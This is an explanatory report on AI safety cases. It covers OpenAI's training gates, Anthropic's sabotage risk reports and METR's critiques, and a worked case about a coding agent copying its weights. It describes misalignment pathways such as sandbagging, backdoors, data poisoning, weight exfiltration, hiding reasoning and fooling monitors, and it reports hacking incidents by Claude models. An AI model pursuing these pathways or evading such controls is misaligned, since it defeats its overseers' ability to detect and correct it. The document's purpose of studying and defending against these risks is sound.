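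1. **Alignment training.** The developer has to show that training is unlikely to teach bad behaviour. Staff and automated tools review the training data, adjust the graders and repair faulty practice tasks. A faulty task might let a model earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
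2. **Containment.** The developer secures both the isolated environment in which the model works and the research computers that host it, with several layers of protection. Red teams attack these continually. The developer keeps records of everything agents do in training, testing and internal use, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
3. **Monitoring.** The developer runs monitors with high recall, which means that they catch a large share of the bad behaviour that occurs, usually at the price of more false alarms. The requirement covers known types of misbehaviour. A new type might still get through.

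Once the team has written its argument, another team member looks for holes in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. This only partly addresses the self-fulfilling prophecy that Haddon-Cave criticised, because the dissenter is a colleague who may share the team's assumptions and its wish to proceed with the run.

The argument and the dissent then go to three senior reviewers: the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judged independently, at least one would spot it seven times out of eight. Executives who read the same document and are responsible for the same schedule are unlikely to be that independent. OpenAI tries to change their incentives by holding the leaders in charge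 of a run responsible for its safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

If nobody responds to an urgent alert within a set time during the run, training stops automatically. In August, OpenAI had expected its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The automatic rule is safer when staff are asleep or don't want to make the decision. However, it stops training only if nobody acknowledges the alert, and a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert without resolving it. The company also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

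After a serious incident, investigators look for the cause in the training process. They can remove one element of training and see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often it recurs. Staff receive regular updates and can apply to see the original records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publishes its conclusions and improvements when the investigation ends.

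IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) mentions a further requirement that the developer be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If such a model had graded three other models' outputs during their training before anyone noticed the problem, deleting it would leave its influence in all three, and the developer would have to find and remove that as well.

These rules are detailed, but OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks. OpenAI alone also decides whether to continue at every step.

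### From research to staff use to release

In November 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to the rest of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the safeguards into three stages. During research, the company concentrates on containing the model. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to protect against misuse by customers and misalignment on a large scale. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

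OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, while its strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This promise is unusually testable, because OpenAI could rehearse the halt hundreds of times and publish the results. But a rehearsal would show only how fast the system stops once somebody has noticed a problem.

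The review before staff use had a precedent in Astra, which OpenAI had required to go through an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use it. That requirement is firmer than the risk assessment in the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal use only "in some cases".

The boundary between research and use can be hard to draw. A model that grades another model's work is doing a job for the company, even if it interacts only with other software. The sensible test is what a model can affect, so a research model that produces training data for the next generation of models is already in use and should be reviewed before it starts producing that data.

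### A shared threshold measured by perplexity

A company that follows these rules on its own may fall behind one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common rules in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles. One is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

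OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it assigned to the token that did come next at position *i*. Over a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, and lower scores are better.

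Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and a developer can track it throughout training, so it suits a requirement that may take effect partway through a run. But comparing two companies' scores requires using the same text and adjusting for the different ways they divide text into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes an agent dangerous. The same weights have the same perplexity on a given passage whether or not the agent has a web browser, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, and the danger threshold will depend heavily on which tests those are.

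The first safety check would concern monitorability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). AISI defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a reasonable place to start because a developer who can't see what a model is doing will struggle to show anything else about its behaviour. But AISI warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Passing the check at one threshold is therefore weak evidence that a system will pass at the next.

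The proposal does not say where the first threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass the check. The limits are also supposed to move as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. Downes concludes that this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when somebody produces evidence is still a limit, but it fairly describes the current text. Without a threshold or a pass mark, nobody could use the proposal to tell a company to stop.

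### What should reopen an accepted case

A safety case covers a stated system in a stated setting, so a change to either can invalidate it. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes assurance as work that lasts from the start of development until the system is retired. Engineers define the system's boundary and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they claim the system is safe. An agent can leave that domain even if its weights stay the same.

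New tools are the clearest example, such as an open internet connection for the coding agent in the previous section. Even a modest tool can matter, because an agent that can send email can ask a person to do something the agent isn't permitted to do itself.

The developer should also review the safety case after further training, even when the training is meant to correct a fault. Repeating every test after every small update would be very expensive, so a practical safety case would specify in advance which tests the developer must repeat after which changes. To justify repeating only some tests, the developer would need evidence that those tests detect the side effects of retraining.

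Wider access raises the total risk even when the agent stays the same. If 2,000 staff use the coding agent and the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, giving it to 20,000 people who use it in the same way raises the risk to about 1 in 100. The new users may also set different tasks or have less practice in spotting mistakes, which would change the risk per task.

Teams of agents need their own safety argument because agents working together can act less safely than one agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that much of the difference on software and consulting tasks came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.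 Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

Evidence that one agent reports its errors doesn't show that ten copies working together will. Adding an agent to check the others might weaken the safety case if the others check less as a result. The safety case for a team has to cover how the team divides its work and who is responsible for stopping it. The developer should reopen the case if either changes, just as it should when it adds a new tool.

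Some triggers come from outside the company. A newly discovered security flaw can suddenly undermine containment, and an incident at another company may reveal a pathway that nobody had listed. OpenAI's plan to pause all affected runs when a discovery threatens a safety case is right in principle, but it works only if the company knows which runs rely on the broken assumption. Each safety case should therefore list its assumptions in a form that staff can search.

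### Whether developers will obey their own gates

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will sometimes pause. Anthropic announced delays at all three gates in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

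One company's pause may give everybody else very little extra time before dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay to Anthropic's training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, with the company's smaller-scale research continuing in the meantime. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic might learn or fix in those six weeks, which is the purpose of a gate.

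Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases. Such a case would have to show, for example, that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below 0.25 per cent. He put the chance that companies would succeed at less than 20 per cent if, within four years, they built and used AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He also thought that no company was likely to hold back on its own merely because it had failed to make such a case.

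Part of his argument is technical. Developers would have to protect the model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and he thought no company was likely to achieve this in four years without crippling its productivity. They would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against the people overseeing it. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that all the available evidence would turn out well and bring his estimate of scheming down to about 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would still take a further twelvefold reduction. Control, meaning safeguards that would work even against a scheming model, could provide some of that reduction. But he gave a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold improvement from control would be infeasible for a company trying to stay competitive.

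Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt calculated that their help could add the equivalent of six years of research. About five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need strong safety cases themselves, because the extra research would be worthless if a system were secretly sabotaging it.

The other part concerns competition. A pause long enough to solve these problems might last many years and would end a company's position as a leading developer. Greenblatt added that in many circumstances he would not want a relatively responsible company to pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risks created by less careful rivals. But almost every company can believe this about itself, and he expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way.

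Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The provision is candid and commercially understandable, but it makes the strength of OpenAI's requirements depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

The pauses of 2026 do little to weaken Greenblatt's argument about competition. He had observed that few companies had officially said that slowing down might ever be good, and two leading ones have since slowed down at real cost. That is evidence against the cruder claim that competition keeps every company from ever stopping. But Greenblatt expected companies to accept small delays for safety. He was writing about pauses of years, and these lasted days or weeks. None of them tested whether a company would wait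 indefinitely for a safety case that it could not complete.

Another reply is that the standard is too high. A developer might make a good case for a narrower claim, such as one covering a year of supervised coding inside one company, long before it could show that existential risk was limited over its whole lifetime. Greenblatt accepts that a case for a 5 per cent risk would be more feasible than one for 0.25 per cent, though he thinks it would probably still need the same level of security. Narrow claims help a company decide whether to begin a particular deployment, but they do not add up to a demonstration that the company as a whole is safe, particularly if it makes a new claim every few weeks.

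Coordination is the most promising answer to the competitive problem. If every leading developer had to meet the same requirement, a company that waited would fall less far behind. OpenAI's November proposal rests on this reasoning, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on the limits. Greenblatt thought strong coordination could be very useful but was unlikely, partly because almost no company was publicly interested in it. OpenAI now is, but its proposal sets no threshold and has not yet required any company to give anything up.

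Some insiders want firmer constraints. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports. A veto held by a chief scientist is weaker protection than a nuclear regulator's refusal, because the company can change its rules or its chief scientist. (A later section covers which governments can legally stop a deployment.)

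Greenblatt suggested that companies could bind themselves more tightly, without waiting for a law, by publishing the exact conditions under which they would pause and asking their employees to hold them to those conditions. He also advised researchers to favour tests that can produce clear evidence of danger over tests that are useful only for completing a safety case. Even if a company would go ahead whatever its safety case concluded, a test result that alarmed its staff, its rivals or a government might change the outcome.

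## Building the argument and testing its weak points

At each gate, the developer presents a written argument, called a safety case, and reviewers need to be able to find where it might be wrong. The safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The writers also list the assumptions they rely on without proof and any defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail.

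Suppose a developer claims that an agent cannot reach its own weights, citing 60 staged attempts that all failed. One successful attempt would show that the claim is false. A logging fault that hid successes would make the evidence unreliable. And if all 60 attempts used the same staff account, the results could be accurate but reveal little about what the agent could do from another account. This last problem is easy to miss because nothing is wrong with the evidence itself.

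### Writing the case down

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in his 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York, rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that by 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

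The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has three kinds of node. The argument node explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it, but writers sometimes leave it out. Feakins and co-authors at York found an example in a published template for showing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", so readers have to guess why results from known attacks would rule out new ones.

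A nested list can hold the same content as a diagram. Here is a small invented case for the coding agent from the section on risk levels:

- Claim 1: During one year of internal use by at most 2,000 staff, this version of the agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying its weights to a computer the company does not control.
  - Context: The agent can read company code and has no open internet connection.
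  - Argument: To copy its weights, the agent has to try, obtain them, and get them out before anyone stops it. Multiplying the three chances gives the risk, provided that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have already happened.
  - Claim 1.1: The chance that the agent tries during the year is at most 1 in 3.
    - Evidence: It made no attempt in 3,000 test tasks or in six months of pilot use.
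    - Defeater: It may have recognised the tests, and the pilot may have offered no opportunity. Unanswered.
  - Claim 1.2: An agent that tries has at most a 1 in 20 chance of obtaining the weights.
    - Evidence: The access controls blocked all 60 staged attempts.
    - Defeater: That figure is for a single attempt. At 1 in 20 each, 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.
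    - Answer: Staff suspend the agent after its first blocked attempt, as drill records show.
  - Claim 1.3: An agent that has the weights has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting them out before staff stop it.
    - Evidence: Staff stopped all 60 staged transfers.
    - Assumption: Staff respond as quickly at night as they did in the drills.
    - Defeater: An agent that can beat the access controls may also be able to fool the monitors. Partly answered, because the testers knew how the monitors worked.

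The three figures multiply to 1 in 1,200, which meets the limit. But nobody has answered the defeater under claim 1.1, and without that claim the risk could be as high as 1 in 400. Learning more about what the agent tends to do is difficult, so the developer would probably do better to run 180 staged attempts to get past the access controls. If the controls blocked every attempt, that would support a figure of 1 in 60 for claim 1.2, and the case would meet its limit even if the agent were certain to try.

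### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that much of the research on AI safety cases builds on.

An inability argument must show that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried and nobody tried to stop it. The developer makes a serious effort to get the system's best performance, then tests whether it can do something the harm would require. This is the simplest argument because it does not depend on the system's motives. It fails once the system passes the tests, and it becomes doubtful earlier if the tests are so easy that they cannot distinguish a fairly capable system from a dangerous one.

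A control argument has to show that the system could not cause the harm with the company's safeguards in place, even if it tried. To support this claim, people or other models usually play the part of a hostile agent and try to defeat the safeguards. The argument holds only while those testers are at least as good at finding attacks as the real system. It also weakens if the system gains more access than the safeguards were built for.

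A trustworthiness argument has to show that the system would not cause the harm even though it could. It must cover unusual situations as well as ordinary ones, including those where the system believes nobody is watching. The claim can still be true of a more capable system, but the evidence for it is weaker, because a more capable system with bad aims would be better at behaving well in tests.

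In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that the system is safe. It must first show that the advisers are at least as reliable as human experts on such questions and have no reason to mislead. Clymer and his co-authors had in mind systems too capable for people to assess directly. Here more capability helps, as long as the advisers really are trustworthy, but the developer needs some other argument to establish that. (The section on judging systems more capable than their judges covers the methods.)

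One safety case can combine several kinds of argument. Claims 1.2 and 1.3 above are control claims, and claim 1.1 is a trustworthiness claim. If a weaker model monitors the coding agent, the control argument may also need an inability argument showing that the monitor isn't capable enough to conspire with the agent. As systems improve, developers can expect to rely less on inability and more on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference, with each step requiring evidence that is harder to get.

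### Anthropic's pilot report

The first long attempt at such a case for a real model was the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic completed in October 2025. Sam Bowman, who worked on it, calls it the first document from a leading AI company that could reasonably be described as a safety case for loss of control. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic chose the weaker name "risk report" because in other industries a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety lacks.

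Anthropic had planned to make three largely separate arguments, about inability, trustworthiness and control, so that the case would still hold if one of them failed. None was strong enough. On inability, Bowman said that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. On trustworthiness, he was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out that some rare context would make a model depart from its normal behaviour. On control, neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the necessary infrastructure.

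The team started instead from nine pathways to a catastrophe. Each is an action that could set one up, rather than the catastrophe itself:

1. Quietly underperforming across a wide range of safety research.
2. Sabotaging particular pieces of safety research.
3. Planting backdoors in code to help later misaligned models.
4. Poisoning the training data of later models.
5. Leaking information to damage the developer.
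6. Copying its weights out and operating on its own.
7. Running inside the company, persistently and without authorisation.
8. Sabotaging research at other large AI developers.
9. Sabotaging decisions in major governments.

The team then defended a few dozen small claims and spent a couple of pages on each pathway, explaining how the relevant claims combined to make it unlikely. Anthropic (2025) used three of the claims across pathways. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, particularly those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that on complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

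These claims are more reassuring about pathways that need a long plan carried out without mistakes than about a single harmful act, which needs no sustained effort and little concealment. Of the pathways, Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, but it also considered them furthest from a catastrophe. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", though the team could not agree on a probability.

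The report came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4, which had been on sale since May. Anthropic's policy did not require such a report for a model of that ability. The argument also covered Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had already seen warning signs that those two models could recognise tests.

An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, separately checked the facts and wrote critiques. Both agreed with the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the argument on all nine pathways but raises a serious doubt about the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic's evidence concerned complex tasks, whereas keeping quiet about a bad motive and recognising a test might both be simple. METR thought a model could learn in training to keep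 quiet about a bad motive without ever reasoning about it in writing. If so, the good results in Anthropic's tests of the model's goals were weaker evidence than Anthropic assumed.

METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or penalised the content of the model's written reasoning. Such rewards and penalties can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR also wanted to interview employees to check the answers, but had done only one interview when it published.

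Much of the work behind the report was finding out what would happen inside Anthropic if a model misbehaved. Bowman's team talked to hundreds of people to learn who would see the behaviour, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. The team found that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways. The oil platform operator similarly discovered its missing shutdown valves while writing a safety case. The pilot took about six months, and Bowman advises other developers to start early.

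### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has since written several more assessments of the risk from misalignment. Its ratings have gone up.

| Date | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
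| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The June rating shows how hard it is for a reader to tell these categories apart. The assessment's executive summary originally gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic later corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document.

The method changed more than the ratings. In 2025 the first general claim was that the model was unreliable at complex work. According to METR (2026), the first claim in the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 was that models trained by Anthropic's current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and the second was that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of such goals. The argument was shifting from the model's inability to its trustworthiness, as one would expect when models improve. METR mainly disagreed about how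 sensitive the assessment was, which matters more when the case relies on it more.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, added evidence from monitoring training. It also examined skills that a deceptive model would need, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The update also argued that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued its own aims. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, questioned whether the assessment was that reliable.

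By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered eight pathways, and leaks were no longer among them. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and assess them. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly argues that it would have seen signs of a given problem if the problem existed, and that inference fails if models can hide the signs. Anthropic acknowledges this and lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than expected as a limitation. Partly because of such uncertainty, it rated the risk "low", although its individual claims pointed to "very low".

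thezvi thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but notes that most of the evidence for it comes from tests, where a model with such capabilities might recognise what was going on. He rejects another claim, that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment it did not know about. If the misalignment had spread that widely without anyone noticing, he argues, there would be little reason to expect Anthropic to have stopped its effects. The objection is persuasive, though Anthropic relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely in the first place.

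Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a July review found three hacking incidents but missed a fourth because it had overlooked some transcripts. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote its February report on that model. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It saw no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, so they do not show that the models have covert capabilities. But if Anthropic can overlook behaviour that a model made no effort to hide, the lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than its reports have assumed.

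METR has been more critical of Anthropic's arguments about a different danger, that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November 2026 review of the August report, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the August section on misalignment a lighter review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not the underlying evidence.

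### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic complaint from safety engineering, that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and a test such as firing birds into it is one step among many. They say AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer could not find anything wrong with it.

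They also question the reason for adopting safety cases at all. The founding papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, cite the method's use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That precedent doesn't support AI developers who don't use those industries' techniques. This objection is right, but the precedent was never strong evidence, since Sujan and colleagues could not find data showing that safety cases prevent accidents.

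Developers using the York method first list hazards, the potential sources of harm. They remove those they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the others. They then record the residual risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or pay for more safeguards. British regulators expect the owner to keep reducing a risk until further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a risk of extinction is hard to fit into this approach, because its severity seems infinite. They suggest that the rule about disproportionate cost solves the problem, but it doesn't obviously do so, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss. The owner would still need to put a finite value on the harm or set a separate limit on its probability.

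Their worked example, drawn in GSN, has the top goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events, one of which is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument then divides the controls on deceptive alignment into three stages:

- During development, the developer shows what it did in training to make deception less likely.
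- At deployment, it presents the tests and safeguards that apply to the finished model.
- After deployment, it shows how it will detect deception that the earlier controls missed.

The paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, as an example of risk reduction that might go into such a case. They trained models to reason about written safety rules before acting, a method called deliberative alignment, and scheming fell from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The developer would record the remaining scheming as residual risk, for the owner to accept or reduce further.

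This structure is better than a list of test results because it shows where in the process each safeguard acts, so a reviewer can see if a stage has no safeguard. But its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it shows what a case would look like without establishing that any particular model is safe. It also has the weaknesses of that research. If the training also made models better at recognising tests, some of the fall may occur only in tests. And if a 1 per cent rate carried over to real use, there would be 100,000 cases of scheming a day in a service handling 10 million daily tasks. An owner could hardly accept that as residual risk without strong evidence that other safeguards would catch them.

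Habli and six co-authors proposed a broader frame in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and makes the trade-offs explicit. An integrated case connects the technical argument with the social setting in which people use the system. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including close attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. For the coding agent, this would mean asking whether the access controls work, whether the monitoring intrudes on staff, and whether tired staff would respond to an alert at night. Such a case would be more complete but longer, and its writers would still need to show that the agent won't copy itself.

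AI developers' practice moved somewhat closer to the York position during 2026. Anthropic's reports now include evidence from training and describe a review before internal use, and OpenAI's guidelines require documentation before a training run continues.

### Arguments written to reach a fixed conclusion

A complete and well-drawn safety case can still be worthless if its writers decided on the answer beforehand. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork instead of using it to look for dangers. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, handed the case over with 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

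Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies system safety, thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She wanted analysts to try to show how the system could be unsafe.

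AI developers have the usual reasons for this bias, including sales and competition, and their evidence is more open to interpretation than a measurement of metal fatigue. Ryan Greenblatt has criticised AI safety cases on similar grounds. Feakins and colleagues report that he worries about "epistemic effects", meaning the effect of safety cases on how people reason, and would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. He prefers risk reports, in which a developer estimates the risk, whether it is high or low.

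Anthropic uses that name but still argues for a conclusion in its documents. It begins the introduction to its February report on Opus 4.6 by saying that the report "argues that Claude Opus 4.6 does not pose a significant risk". The higher rating in August is some evidence that the answer wasn't fixed in advance. However, Axios reported that the company was not slowing its development broadly, so the higher rating had little effect on it. A report whose honest conclusion required the company to stop would be a better test of its independence.

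### How doubt accumulates

Even honest writers can be too confident in a long argument. Suppose a case holds only if 30 claims are all true, and reviewers are 99 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole case, reviewers would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each claim, far more than anyone can justify for a statement about a model's goals.

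The claims in a real case are rarely independent, and how they are related affects confidence in the whole case. If a case needs 30 claims to be true and each is held with 99 per cent confidence, overall confidence could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if no two claims could be false at the same time, to 99 per cent, if a single mistake would make them all false together. Readers can't work out the overall confidence from a case that gives only a figure for each claim.

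Independent arguments can raise confidence again. If either of two arguments would be enough on its own, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is sound. Anthropic's plan for three pillars relied on this. But suppose both arguments depend on the model being unable to hide its reasoning, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it can. Confidence then falls to about 86 per cent, and adding more arguments that depend on the same assumption cannot raise it above 90 per cent. This is why so much of the August report depends on its first claim.

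The possibility that a safety case is flawed can account for most of the risk, even though a flawed case doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. Suppose the annual risk is at most 1 in 1,000 if the case is sound and 1 in 20 if it contains a serious mistake, and the chance of such a mistake is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then at most 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 6 in 1,000, which is six times the limit in the case. Most of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so the developer would gain more by having somebody search for mistakes than by improving a safeguard against a risk that is already low.

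### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to keep a public list of defeaters, each with its answer or an admission that there isn't one. METR made a similar request when it asked Anthropic to identify in the pilot report which evidence would have changed the conclusion if that evidence had come out differently. A list makes known defeaters harder to forget, but it will miss any that nobody has thought of. According to thezvi, Anthropic sometimes concedes a point in its reports without changing the conclusion, so reviewers should also check that each unanswered defeater has affected the rating.

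A developer can also appoint someone to argue the other side, as OpenAI does with its required dissent. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that the two would work badly together, and a risk case addresses Leveson's criticism more directly than anything in the York example. Its value depends on giving the opposing writers as much time and access as the developer's own team, which is expensive.

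Predictions are harder to adjust to fit the results if they are made before testing. METR recommended that Anthropic forecast how its models would perform before testing them, so that surprises would be visible. It also suggested testing the monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and on incidents that people had found by other means. Anthropic could then measure how often its monitors catch misbehaviour instead of asserting that it would have noticed, at least for the kinds tested. METR doubted that Anthropic could learn much about subtle misalignment from its existing exercises with such models, because the behaviour trained into them was so broad and easy to trigger.

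An outside assessor can write the report instead of the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. An outside assessor has less reason than the developer to want a favourable answer, but it depends on the companies for most of its information and knows their systems less well than they do.

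Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, its own model. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the assessments that the case relies on. That objection was useful, and the review takes little effort to repeat. But its reliability, like that of the rest of the report, depends on whether the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, a misaligned Claude could write a critical review that leaves out the most important flaw.

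## Testing what the agent can do and what it tends to do

An inability argument rests on what an agent can do, while a trustworthiness argument rests on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. In a capability test, testers ask the agent to do its best at something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer. In a propensity test, they give it a chance to do something forbidden and see whether it does. An agent that recognises a test can make the results misleading by performing worse than it could in a capability test or behaving better than it normally would in a propensity test.

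### Getting the agent's best performance

It is easier to show that an agent has an ability than that it lacks one. An agent that fails to break into a practice network may be unable to, or it may have refused, lacked the right tools or needed more attempts. Testers therefore try to draw out an agent's full ability, which they call elicitation, by switching off safeguards, supplying tools and varying the instructions. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less of the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, covers how well a helpful-only version planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign.

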